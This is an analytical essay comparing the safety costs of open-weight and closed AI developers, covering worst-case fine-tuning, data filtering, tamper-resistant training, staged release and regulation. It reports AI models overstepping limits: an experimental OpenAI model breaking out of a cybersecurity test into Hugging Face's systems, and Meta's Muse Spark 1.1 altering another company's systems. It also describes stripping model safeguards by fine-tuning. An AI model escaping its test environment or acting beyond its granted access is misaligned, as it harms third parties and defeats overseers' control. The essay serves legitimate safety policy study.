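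A company can also switch off a hosted model. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns about a possible jailbreak. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the same day, saying it had no other way to comply. Presumably it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the suspension would have stopped only its own service.

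Incident response is mostly a fixed cost. A company that wants to be able to respond to an incident on a Sunday night has to pay people to be on call every Sunday night. Each incident adds its own work, such as finding the cause and writing new tests, but restoring an earlier version of the model for 500 million users doesn't take a hundred times as many engineers as restoring it for five million.

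### What open release does and does not rule out

Casper and colleagues argue that the usual safeguards of closed developers, including classifiers and the enforcement of usage rules, give no reliable assurance for open-weight models. An open-weight developer cannot do this kind of safety work on downloaded copies of its model, but it can do it on any copies it runs for customers.

Companies' answers to a 2026 Future of Life Institute survey show that an open-weight developer can have much the same emergency arrangements as a closed one. The survey asked which of five emergency measures each company had in place, and Z.ai, an open-weight developer, ticked all five. Besides the duty roster and the 12-hour rollback, it reported that it had tested restricting a model's abilities at short notice, held a live emergency drill within the past year, and set up a 24-hour line of communication with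 government agencies. OpenAI ticked none of the boxes, but described similar abilities in its own words and cited the GPT-4o rollback. Anthropic supplied only links to its policies. The answers are self-reported and differ in format, so they don't show that Z.ai is better prepared.

If GLM-5.3 turned out to have a dangerous fault, Z.ai could switch its apps, its API and its own staff to an older model within 12 hours. Other companies that host GLM-5.3 would have to decide for themselves whether to do the same, and someone with a private copy might never hear about the problem.

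A developer that offers a model through its own service for a few weeks before publishing the weights can use that time to find faults while it can still correct them for all users. When only security partners and API customers could use GLM-5.3, for example, a rollback would have reached almost everyone with access. Finding and correcting faults during this period requires operating staff, so a careful open release can increase spending on *O*.

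When people run a model outside the developer's own service, the developer can supply safety tools but cannot make anyone use them. It might publish the main model's weights with a guard model, a separate classifier that checks requests and answers. Casper and colleagues consider such tools very valuable, but note that anyone running the model can easily disable them. Users can also ignore a recommended system prompt or turn off software that labels text as AI-generated.

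A guard model is still worth publishing because many people who run open-weight models want them to behave safely, though a criminal will leave it out. A bank that builds a customer chatbot on downloaded weights can run the guard model on its own server, where its customers cannot switch it off. The bank then controls the guard model and pays to run it on every request, while the developer pays only to build and update it.

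Closed developers also have limited control, because a ban only cuts a user off from one company's models. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other documents from the user mentioned experiments on local machines with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm these experiments, and it is not known which tools the campaign used.

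OpenAI banned the account. If the operators were also running DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5 on their own machines, neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had an account to ban or any way to find out. OpenAI learned about the local models only because the user kept using ChatGPT for paperwork. Its monitoring produced useful information about a threat, but that doesn't mean it stopped the threat.

### How the costs grow with use

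The cost of operating safety work can be written as a sum:

*O* = *F* + *aQ* + *bU* + *cN*

*F* is the fixed cost of investigators, on-call engineers and classifier designers. *Q* is the number of requests, *U* the number of users and *N* the number of incidents. The lowercase letters are the average costs of handling one request, one user and one incident.

Suppose a closed developer spends $26 million a year on operating safety: $20 million in fixed costs, $1 million on scanning requests, $4 million on account enforcement and $1 million on incidents. (The figures are invented.) Its model then becomes popular, so requests and users both increase tenfold, while incidents double. Scanning now costs $10 million, enforcement $40 million and incidents $2 million, which raises the total to $72 million. The company's spending on operating safety has almost tripled, although its model, classifiers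 and rules are the same and it has done no additional testing.

Better engineering can instead lower what a company spends on running classifiers. If it cut their overhead from 23.7% to 1%, its traffic could grow almost 24-fold before they cost as much to run as they had originally. Total spending may therefore rise simply because a company has more customers, or fall because it has found a cheaper method.

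An open-weight developer that started with the same $26 million could gain just as many users while its own *O* stayed close to that amount, if the new users downloaded the model or reached it through other companies' servers.

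## Safety work that open release requires before publication

A developer can't recall or correct downloaded copies of a model, so it has to do most of its safety work on an open-weight model before publication. After publication, the only safeguards in every copy are those built into the weights, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Casper and colleagues hold that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough retraining on enough data, so a developer can only make this harder. The developer therefore needs to know before publication how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, and to leave as little as possible for an attacker to recover.

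### Worst-case fine-tuning tests

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before deciding whether to publish it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Developers of open-weight models used to estimate possible harm mainly by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but Wallace, Watkins and colleagues object that a determined attacker will change the model first.

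OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the test was meant to determine whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the level OpenAI calls High capability, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

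The researchers imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and has a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first produced a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests. They then trained it for biology on specialist questions and searching the web, and for cybersecurity on 264 practice challenges from public hacking competitions.

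In biology, the retraining raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. But the retrained model beat o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time, on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and scored roughly three to five points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

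The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and no model in the comparison, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and stopping too early, which more hacking practice did not fix. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, and the company published the model.

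Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with other open-weight models is biased. They retrained only gpt-oss, so they compared its worst case with the ordinary versions of the other models and probably overstated how much it added to what those models could already do. But their specialist training data were limited and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

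The cybersecurity result also describes a model from mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. A little over a year later, Kimi K3.1 Pro could exploit most of the real software flaws in Moonshot's own test. More generally, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

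Wallace and colleagues don't say what their test cost. Spending as much as the attacker they imagined would take at least $1 million in computing, but OpenAI already had much of what it needed, including its training software, browsing data from an earlier product and biology tests that it uses for closed models. For one of those tests, biologists with doctorates wrote questions about 52 laboratory procedures, and 12 experts answered a sample to set a human standard. Such a test is part of the common core of safety work because it works equally well on a closed model. Retraining the model was the extra work that open release required. A developer with no tests of its own would have to pay for both the tests and the retraining.

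The staff costs are just as hard to find in a headcount. Five authors wrote the paper, and they thank eight other people for help with training, evaluations and outside feedback. Some of them presumably belonged to teams that a count of safety researchers would leave out. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing. A company can lose customers because of a delay, but no safety budget includes that loss.

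OpenAI had good reason to assume that people would tamper with the model. According to Özcan and colleagues, hundreds of versions without the safeguards have appeared since its release. Most people who download one need no budget or machine learning expertise, because someone else has already removed the safeguards.

OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model, gpt-oss, for dangerous tasks before releasing it, but did not do the same with its closed flagship. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 survey, OpenAI said it had not fine-tuned its current frontier model this way before release. It had tested "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse requests, and considered this appropriate for models whose weights it does not release. The institute published that answer in July 2025, and OpenAI published gpt-oss in August, along with the results of the fine-tuning.

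Z.ai, which answered under its Chinese name, Zhipu, reported such tests in at least three areas of risk and named five: biological, chemical, cyber-offence, persuasion and political. xAI, whose flagship model was closed, reported none and gave no reason.

Z.ai's answer is difficult to check. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, and it urged Z.ai (Zhipu) to publish its evaluations. In 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before release. Z.ai may have run its tests and kept the results private, and so may DeepSeek and Alibaba. Özcan and colleagues note only that the latter two released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without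 presenting comparable evaluations.

Tse and colleagues call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step" for open-weight models. The test is optional for a closed model, though it could still show what a thief might do with stolen weights. OpenAI could reasonably omit it for its closed models in 2025, and an analyst who marked down every company that skipped it would penalise closed developers for not doing work they had much less need to do.

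Even companies that run the test can put vastly different amounts of effort into it. Casper and colleagues list several ways of modifying a model besides fine-tuning, each with many possible settings. Trying every combination would take too much computing, so each developer has to decide where to stop. One company might spend a few thousand dollars and another a few million, and both could truthfully report that they had tested the worst case. Zhang argues that developers should at least state in advance what skills, money and time their imagined attacker has. Wallace and colleagues did this in part, which makes their result much easier to interpret than a survey answer saying only that the test was run.

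### Filtering the training data

A worst-case test measures what an attacker could recover from a model, and data filtering is meant to reduce that. The developer removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, whereas refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model and teaches the model to withhold it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. A program searched each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen". More than 90% contained too few to cause concern and went straight into the training data. A small classifier read the rest and rejected those that seemed dangerous. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had flagged, 8% to 9% of the total.

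The researchers used the filtered data to train models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They then attacked the models by retraining them on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best safeguards the researchers could add after training, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects.

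The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, or about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost less than $9,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. The share should be even lower for a larger model trained on the same text, because training would take more computing while the filter would still process each document only once.

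A frontier developer might still pay much more. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from less text, need more extensive filtering. A developer may also discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter missed something important. It would then have to retrain the model from the beginning, which could cost far more than running the filter.

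Filtering had much less effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered the training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. If the cuts had worked, o4-mini should have been clearly better at biology, but the two models performed similarly.

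The two results are compatible, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much data rather than too little in *Deep Ignorance*, while OpenAI kept about half of the biology data it had cut. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of a filter probably matter a great deal. They also note that developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used. When a company reports only that it filtered its data, outsiders can't tell whether its filtering was closer to that in *Deep Ignorance* or to OpenAI's for gpt-oss.

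O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small, handled only text and had not been trained to follow instructions. They measured dangerous knowledge with mostly multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. They also note that a different attack might succeed where theirs failed.

The retraining attack was not especially large. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues reply that good data may be harder to get than computing power. They took their attack data from a collection of biological, chemical and cybersecurity material that, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody has yet established how much protection the difficulty of getting data gives.

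A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone else supplies. When the researchers gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. This weakness matters more as models gain access to search tools. A closed developer could benefit from it by filtering its model and giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

Filtering training data seems to be better at removing knowledge than at preventing harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a biological weapon, and that those facts come from a small share of its training documents. But a model can produce abuse or comply with a harmful request without any such facts. Hacking poses a different problem because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question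 whether a filter can separate offensive from defensive knowledge. This overlap may help explain why Moonshot's filter only modestly reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

Closed developers also filter data. OpenAI reused filters for gpt-oss that it had built for GPT-4o, so it had already paid to develop them for a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues give closed developers another reason to do this work. They argue that a model that stays harmless even after determined retraining probably lacks the dangerous ability altogether, which makes this result stronger evidence of safety than a refusal.

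### Tamper-resistant training

Filtering has to happen before or during the main training run. Tamper-resistant training usually comes afterwards, when the model may already have dangerous knowledge. It aims to build safeguards into the weights so that removing them would take an effort closer to retraining the model than to brief fine-tuning. Some methods simulate tampering during training so that the model learns to stay safe after it is tampered with. Others try to disrupt the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

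These methods have generally performed better in their inventors' tests than in other people's. Casper and colleagues report that inventors often claim a new defence can resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best held for only several hundred training steps. The few that outlasted the others tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which a developer would be reluctant to accept in a product.

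Ordinary users can weaken these safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested two leading methods by retraining the protected models on harmless encyclopaedia text, and some of the dangerous knowledge came back. Models trained on filtered data were unaffected. A hospital that adapts a model to its medical notes could therefore remove some of the model's protection.

The two approaches work better together. Adding one of these methods to the filtered models made them worse at using dangerous passages that the researchers supplied, which filtering alone could not achieve. But no combination withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied passages. Teaching models false information about biological threats was meant to lower their scores on the dangerous material, but it often raised them.

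Spending on tamper resistance is a poor guide to how well a published model is protected. A company could pay for a large research team and still release a model whose safeguards fail after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Another might spend little because it sees no method worth using yet. The Future of Life Institute nonetheless advised Meta in July 2025 to invest significantly more in technical safety research, especially tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues also want more research, but they say it is not yet clear whether developers can make models resistant enough to meaningfully hinder misuse.

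### Staged release

A developer can make time for this work by giving a few people access before everyone else. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 after the model turned out to be better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights to strengthen the safeguards first.

Z.ai's test results show why it was concerned. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find software flaws, up from 77.2 for the previous model, GLM-5.2, and slightly ahead of two leading closed models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit such flaws, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. KIberblick notes that GLM-5.3 remained behind the closed models at exploitation.

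The outside testers included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies, among them Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that these trials uncovered 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. Z.ai learned from the trials what the model could do in expert hands. If software makers learned of the flaws in time, they could also fix them before attackers had the model.

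Z.ai then spent two more weeks on safety evaluation (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026) and published the weights on 28 August. The GLM-5.3 licence requires a security review only if an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion wants to offer the model to others as a service.

Two weeks is long enough for more tests and perhaps some additional safety training, but far too short to filter the training data and retrain a frontier model. A staged release can therefore expose a problem that the developer cannot fix quickly, and the developer must then either publish anyway or hold the weights back for months.

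The cost of staging is partly hidden because the universities and security companies did work that Z.ai would otherwise have needed its own staff to do. The delay may also have brought in some money. While Z.ai held back the weights, anyone who wanted to use GLM-5.3 had to go through Z.ai, and some presumably paid.

More technical forms of staged release exist, but they are not yet practical for large models. For example, a developer could publish part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers. Casper and colleagues explain that the two parts would have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down, and that researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part.

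### Lower danger thresholds for open weights

In a November 2026 framework that combines these kinds of work, Tse and colleagues from Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that open release moves the burden of reducing risk "upstream to pre-training and outward to the broader ecosystem". They also argue that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

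Many AI companies set capability thresholds at which they must add safeguards or stop a release. Tse and colleagues give two main reasons for setting these thresholds lower when the weights will be public. People will run the model in many places where nobody monitors it, and more kinds of people will be able to misuse it. An expert team can remove the safeguards and share the result with users who couldn't have removed them on their own. The developer cannot choose which of these people get access.

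The framework also calls for developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get from it after fine-tuning, so a worst-case test is part of deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. Combining this test with a lower threshold could count the same risk twice, because testing the fine-tuned model already accounts for the loss of its safeguards. A lower threshold still makes sense to account for the fact that nobody can cut off a user who turns out to be dangerous.

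Tse and colleagues don't say how large this margin should be. They recommend an overall judgement that includes how well a society could withstand an attack. They note that open weights can help by giving defenders tools that they can adapt and run themselves. The same model might therefore be acceptable one year but not another, depending on the state of cyber defences or the screening of DNA orders.

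The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model if the risk remains broadly acceptable even after others have modified it. It should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model and suspend the release of a red-zone model. An open-weight developer might have to keep a yellow-zone model on its own servers for longer, or permanently. It would then give up the wide use it hoped to gain from publishing the weights, a loss that would also not appear in any safety budget.

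The framework takes marginal risk into account, which addresses the possible objection that withholding a model achieves little when others can already do the same things. Open-weight models that exceed the best closed models require the most intensive testing, with outside audits, while those well behind require lighter measures. But both Tse and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk can add up. If each developer compares its model only with the last one released, the combined increases could make open-weight models dangerous.

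Z.ai publishes model weights itself, which affects how far its recommendations can be trusted. It knows the practical problems, and it has endorsed a stricter standard for its own kind of release than for closed models. But it also has an interest in a standard that allows such releases to continue. It helped write the framework, which presents the staged release of its own model, GLM-5.3, as an example of good practice, so it is partly assessing its own work.

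### Costs per model rather than per user

Almost all of this work is finished before the first person downloads the model, so its cost does not depend on how many people do. A simple formula for *R*, the work that only open release calls for, is:

*R* = *kM*

*M* is the number of models a developer publishes in a year, and *k* is the average cost of preparing one for open release. Unlike the formula for operating safety work, this one has no term for users or requests.

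Suppose, again with invented figures, that an open-weight developer spends $3 million on safety work before publishing each model and publishes three models a year. It spends $9 million a year whether one million or ten million people use them, which is $9 per user in the first case and 90 cents in the second. By contrast, the closed developer in the earlier example almost tripled its spending on operating safety when use of its models grew tenfold.

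The cost per model can still vary. Retraining a model with 3 trillion parameters takes more computing than retraining one with 120 billion, and a model near the frontier needs more thorough tests. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the training methods or the tools a model can use, so a company that updates its models often will pay more. Reusable filters and tests reduce the cost for later models.

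A small part of the work continues after release and may grow with a model's popularity. For example, the developer may want to look for modified versions on public sites, and a popular model will probably have more of them. But the developer can apply what it learns only to its next model, as part of that model's fixed cost.

Fixed costs weigh most heavily on small developers, which have fewer staff and less revenue to cover the same work on each model.

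## Whether the missing costs are saved or passed on to others

An open-weight developer doesn't pay to monitor downloaded copies of its model, filter their answers or cut off people who misuse them. It may save this money because nobody needs to do the work. Someone else, such as a cloud company, may do the work and bear the cost. Or the work may be needed but not done, in which case any harm falls on third parties. The developer spends nothing on this work in all three cases, so you can't tell from its budget which one happened.

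### Saved, passed on or unpaid

Some operating work exists only because a company runs a service. For example, people who run a model on their own machines have no accounts to lose, so no one has to handle appeals against mistaken bans. An open-weight developer saves that money without passing the cost on to anyone else. It also saves most of the cost of preventing distillation.

Other costs pass to whoever runs the open-weight model. For example, a bank that adds a guard model to its chatbot pays for screening that a closed developer would have done at least partly itself.

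A cost can grow or shrink when it passes to someone else. In a hypothetical example, a closed developer spends $20 million a year on investigators, on-call engineers and other fixed costs of safety operations. If ten companies host an open model and each spends $3 million a year on the same things, the total is $30 million, although the model's developer spends nothing on them. The total could also be lower, because a large cloud company already employs people to look for abuse and can add one more model to their work.

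Image generators are a clear example of a cost that developers don't pay. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can refuse a request for such material and report the person who made it. When the model runs on the offender's machine, nobody refuses the request or reports the offender. Victims are harmed and police have to deal with the material, but neither the harm nor the police work appears in any company's safety budget.

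### From the publisher to the private user

A single release can lead to all three outcomes, depending on who runs the model. Meta can monitor, filter and cut off use of Muse Spark Open only on its own servers. For all other copies, it has only its licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives an example of how little a licence may achieve: the alleged use of Meta's earlier open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence terms explicitly prohibited.

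The next company in the chain is often a repository such as Hugging Face, which held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. A repository can take down a dangerous model, but checking every one would be expensive. At one hour each, checking 200,000 models would take nearly 100 people a full year.

Repositories have not stopped modified models from spreading. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and some people share modified models specifically for harmful uses. A repository that left such models online would save the cost of checking them, and other people would bear any harm.

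A cloud host such as Together AI or Groq can monitor, filter and cut off use that Meta cannot, and it pays for whatever monitoring it chooses to do. When Özcan and colleagues reviewed the rules in July 2025, the United States had no enforceable framework specifically for developing or deploying open-weight models. A host could therefore be able to monitor a model's use without having any AI-specific duty to do so.

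Amazon's Ergo has a shorter chain because Amazon built the model and runs it on its own cloud service. The cost of monitoring that service stays within Amazon, although it may appear in the cloud division's budget rather than the Ergo team's.

Governments could require hosts and repositories to do more. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a US ban on a dangerous open model could work because people would need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights, or a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach companies and customers abroad. A ban would do little about copies already on private machines. But it would make a banned model much less convenient for ordinary companies and turn a voluntary cost for hosts into a compulsory one.

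A company that builds a product on Muse Spark Open can do still more. A travel company with a booking assistant, for example, knows its customers, can read their conversations, and can limit what the assistant can do. If the travel company runs the model itself, only it can filter requests. If it rents the model from a cloud host, both companies can filter them, which gives users two layers of protection if both do it but none if each assumes the other is doing it.

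The last party in the chain is a private user with two large desktop computers. Nobody else can monitor the model, filter its answers or switch it off. Skipping the monitoring is a real saving if the user is honest and needs little of it, but a dishonest user will not set up a filter to block his own requests. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The answer may not have been good enough to use, but no company could have blocked it or noticed the request.

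Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries. This makes it hard to decide who is accountable for harm. If a model with its safeguards removed helps someone commit fraud, the original developer, the person who removed the safeguards, the repository and the host may each have contributed.

### How EU rules divide the duties

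The EU's AI Act gives most duties for a general-purpose model to its "provider", usually the company that developed it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting those duties, takes account of how hard it is to monitor an open-weight model after release. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code encourages developers to concentrate on building in safeguards before release, documenting the model clearly and warning downstream users about risks. A developer that follows this advice pays to prepare and explain its model, while the companies that run the model pay for most of any monitoring after release.

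A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest treating it as one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. According to the Act's preamble, the company's duties as a model provider should then cover only the modification.

This test is a poor guide to danger because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing. The attacks in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, for example, used at most about 0.05% as much text as the original training, far below a third. Someone who removed a model's safeguards in a similar way and published the result would not become a provider under the Commission's test. A company that used a lot of computing to teach the same model Hungarian might become one, even if its version were no more dangerous than the original.

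Most companies that adapt a model for a product will probably also stay below the threshold. Other parts of the Act regulate certain products, such as those used in hiring. But the duties of a model provider will usually remain with the original developer, which can no longer change the copies those companies run.

### Testing at public expense

Governments do some of the safety work. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, so the cost of its estimates of open-weight models' cyber capabilities does not appear in any developer's budget. In the United States, the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, has advised the federal government to collect evidence on powerful open-weight models and to standardise methods for testing and auditing.

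Academics also test open models, often with public money. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier, and DeepSeek didn't have to hire those researchers.

The US government initially planned to leave open-weight models out of its main testing programme. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of the most capable models before release. The order allows the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release, according to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report from China's state news agency.

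On 4 August, the administration told leading AI companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to two sources in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the guidelines asked only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities to submit them for testing. Submission was voluntary, but industry executives thought refusing would be risky. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported that the framework's definition of a covered model included only closed models.

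The exemption mattered most for American developers such as Nvidia. The framework relies on companies' cooperation, so it could not easily have included Chinese models even without the exemption. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy calls the framework the wrong tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

Within about a week, officials were preparing to change the policy. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) cites a WIRED report that the White House intended to include open models once they reached frontier capabilities. 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), which summarizes the WIRED report more fully, adds that a White House official expected the change in the coming months. Open models would have to reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to be included.

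Some officials worried that the exemption would hurt the companies it was supposed to help, because businesses might avoid open models, even when they cost less, if only closed ones could get official approval. They also recognised that up to 30 days of testing could slow development.

It is unclear whether the change took effect. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that it was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. That raised concerns about the centre's independence, which affects how much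 outsiders can rely on its tests.

While the exemption lasts, public testing helps closed developers more than open-weight ones. OpenAI and Anthropic get an extra cybersecurity test from the government and a form of approval that customers may value. An American open-weight developer has to pay for a comparable test itself or release its model without one. The usual concern is the reverse, that open-weight developers leave the public to pay for their safety work.

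MacCarthy objects that a company's decision to publish its weights does not affect whether its model needs testing. Opponents reply that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. This is a good reason not to rely on refusal rates, but a cybersecurity test that measures what the model can do remains useful after the safeguards are removed. Such a test is most useful before release, when the developer can still decide to keep the weights private.

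### Costs that closed developers pass on

Closed developers leave costs to others too. A business that lets a closed model run code or read company files has to decide what permissions to give it, isolate it from important systems and watch what it does. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face as saying that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model. The customer builds and pays for much of that system whether the model is open or closed.

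Third parties can also bear costs when a closed developer's own precautions fail. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face had to investigate the attack. It first tried closed commercial American models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis of some of the malicious code. This made the investigation harder, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model, which helped to reduce the cost of the accident.

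A similar problem occurred with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. MacCarthy recounts that Irregular, an outside company testing the model's hacking abilities, mistakenly gave the model internet access when setting up the test. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta's safety budget may include Irregular's fee, but it would not normally include the time the other company's staff spent on repairs.

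Monitoring also misses some misuse, and a scammer OpenAI bans can switch to another model. If the scam continues, its victims bear the cost even though OpenAI has paid investigators to find the scam.

These cases show that a closed developer's budget doesn't cover the full cost of making its model safe either, though the two kinds of developer may not pass on equal amounts. A closed developer's corrections protect even customers with no controls of their own, whereas the protection around an open-weight model depends more on the choices of hosts, product builders and users.

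Nobody has good enough data to compare the harm that remains. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but only limited systematic data exist on how common and severe these harms are. Without such data, an analyst can identify unpaid costs on both sides but can't add them up.

### What a developer's budget leaves out

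Total spending on making a model safe can be written as:

*T* = *D* + *H* + *B* + *G*

*D* is the developer's spending, *H* is spending by hosts and repositories, *B* is spending by businesses that build products on the model, and *G* is spending by governments and other outside testers. Harm to third parties is also a cost, but *T* excludes it because it is not spending on safety.

The closed developer in the earlier example spent $26 million a year on operating safety. If it published its weights and shut down its own service, that spending would fall to zero. Perhaps $5 million of it had gone on appeals, stolen keys and other problems of running a service for the public, and private users would no longer create those costs. But the new hosts and product builders might together spend $30 million a year, because each would have to set up its own monitoring. Total spending on operating safety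 would then be $4 million higher, even though the developer was spending nothing.

Higher total spending would not necessarily make the model safer. The $30 million might pay for ten similar monitoring systems and do nothing about private copies. Harm from those copies could be slight or far exceed the $26 million that the developer stopped spending.

A developer's budget is most informative about work that only the developer can do. Only Moonshot could filter the data it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, so nearly all the spending on that work had to come from Moonshot. Outsiders can share the cost of tests before release, as universities and security companies did for GLM-5.3, but only if the developer gives them access. Many more companies can do the safety work involved in operating a published model, and the developer's budget doesn't show how much they spend on it.

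## Measures that compare like with like

A fair comparison separates the work that both kinds of developer can do from the work that depends on how they release their models. One formula for a company's total safety effort is:

*S* = *C* + *H* + *W*

*C* is the common core, *H* is operating work on the developer's own hosted service, and *W* is work that only weight release requires. The formula counts people, in full-time equivalents, whereas the earlier formulas counted dollars. *H* and *W* correspond to *O* and *R* in those formulas. (*H* no longer means spending by outside hosts.)

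### A worked example

In an invented example, closed developer A employs 5,000 people, 400 of whom work on safety. Of these, 220 do operating work and 180 work on the common core, including 60 who test models for dangerous capabilities. Open-weight developer B employs 1,000 people, 50 of whom work on safety. Of these, 10 look after its hosted service, 10 do work that only weight release requires, and 30 work on the core, including 12 who test for dangerous capabilities. A releases six models a year and B releases three.

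| Measure | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety staff | 400 | 50 | A leads 8 to 1 |
| Core staff | 180 | 30 | A leads 6 to 1 |
| All safety staff as a share of employees | 8% | 5% | A leads |
| Core staff as a share of employees | 3.6% | 3% | A leads narrowly |
| Core and weight-release staff as a share of employees | 3.6% | 4% | B leads |
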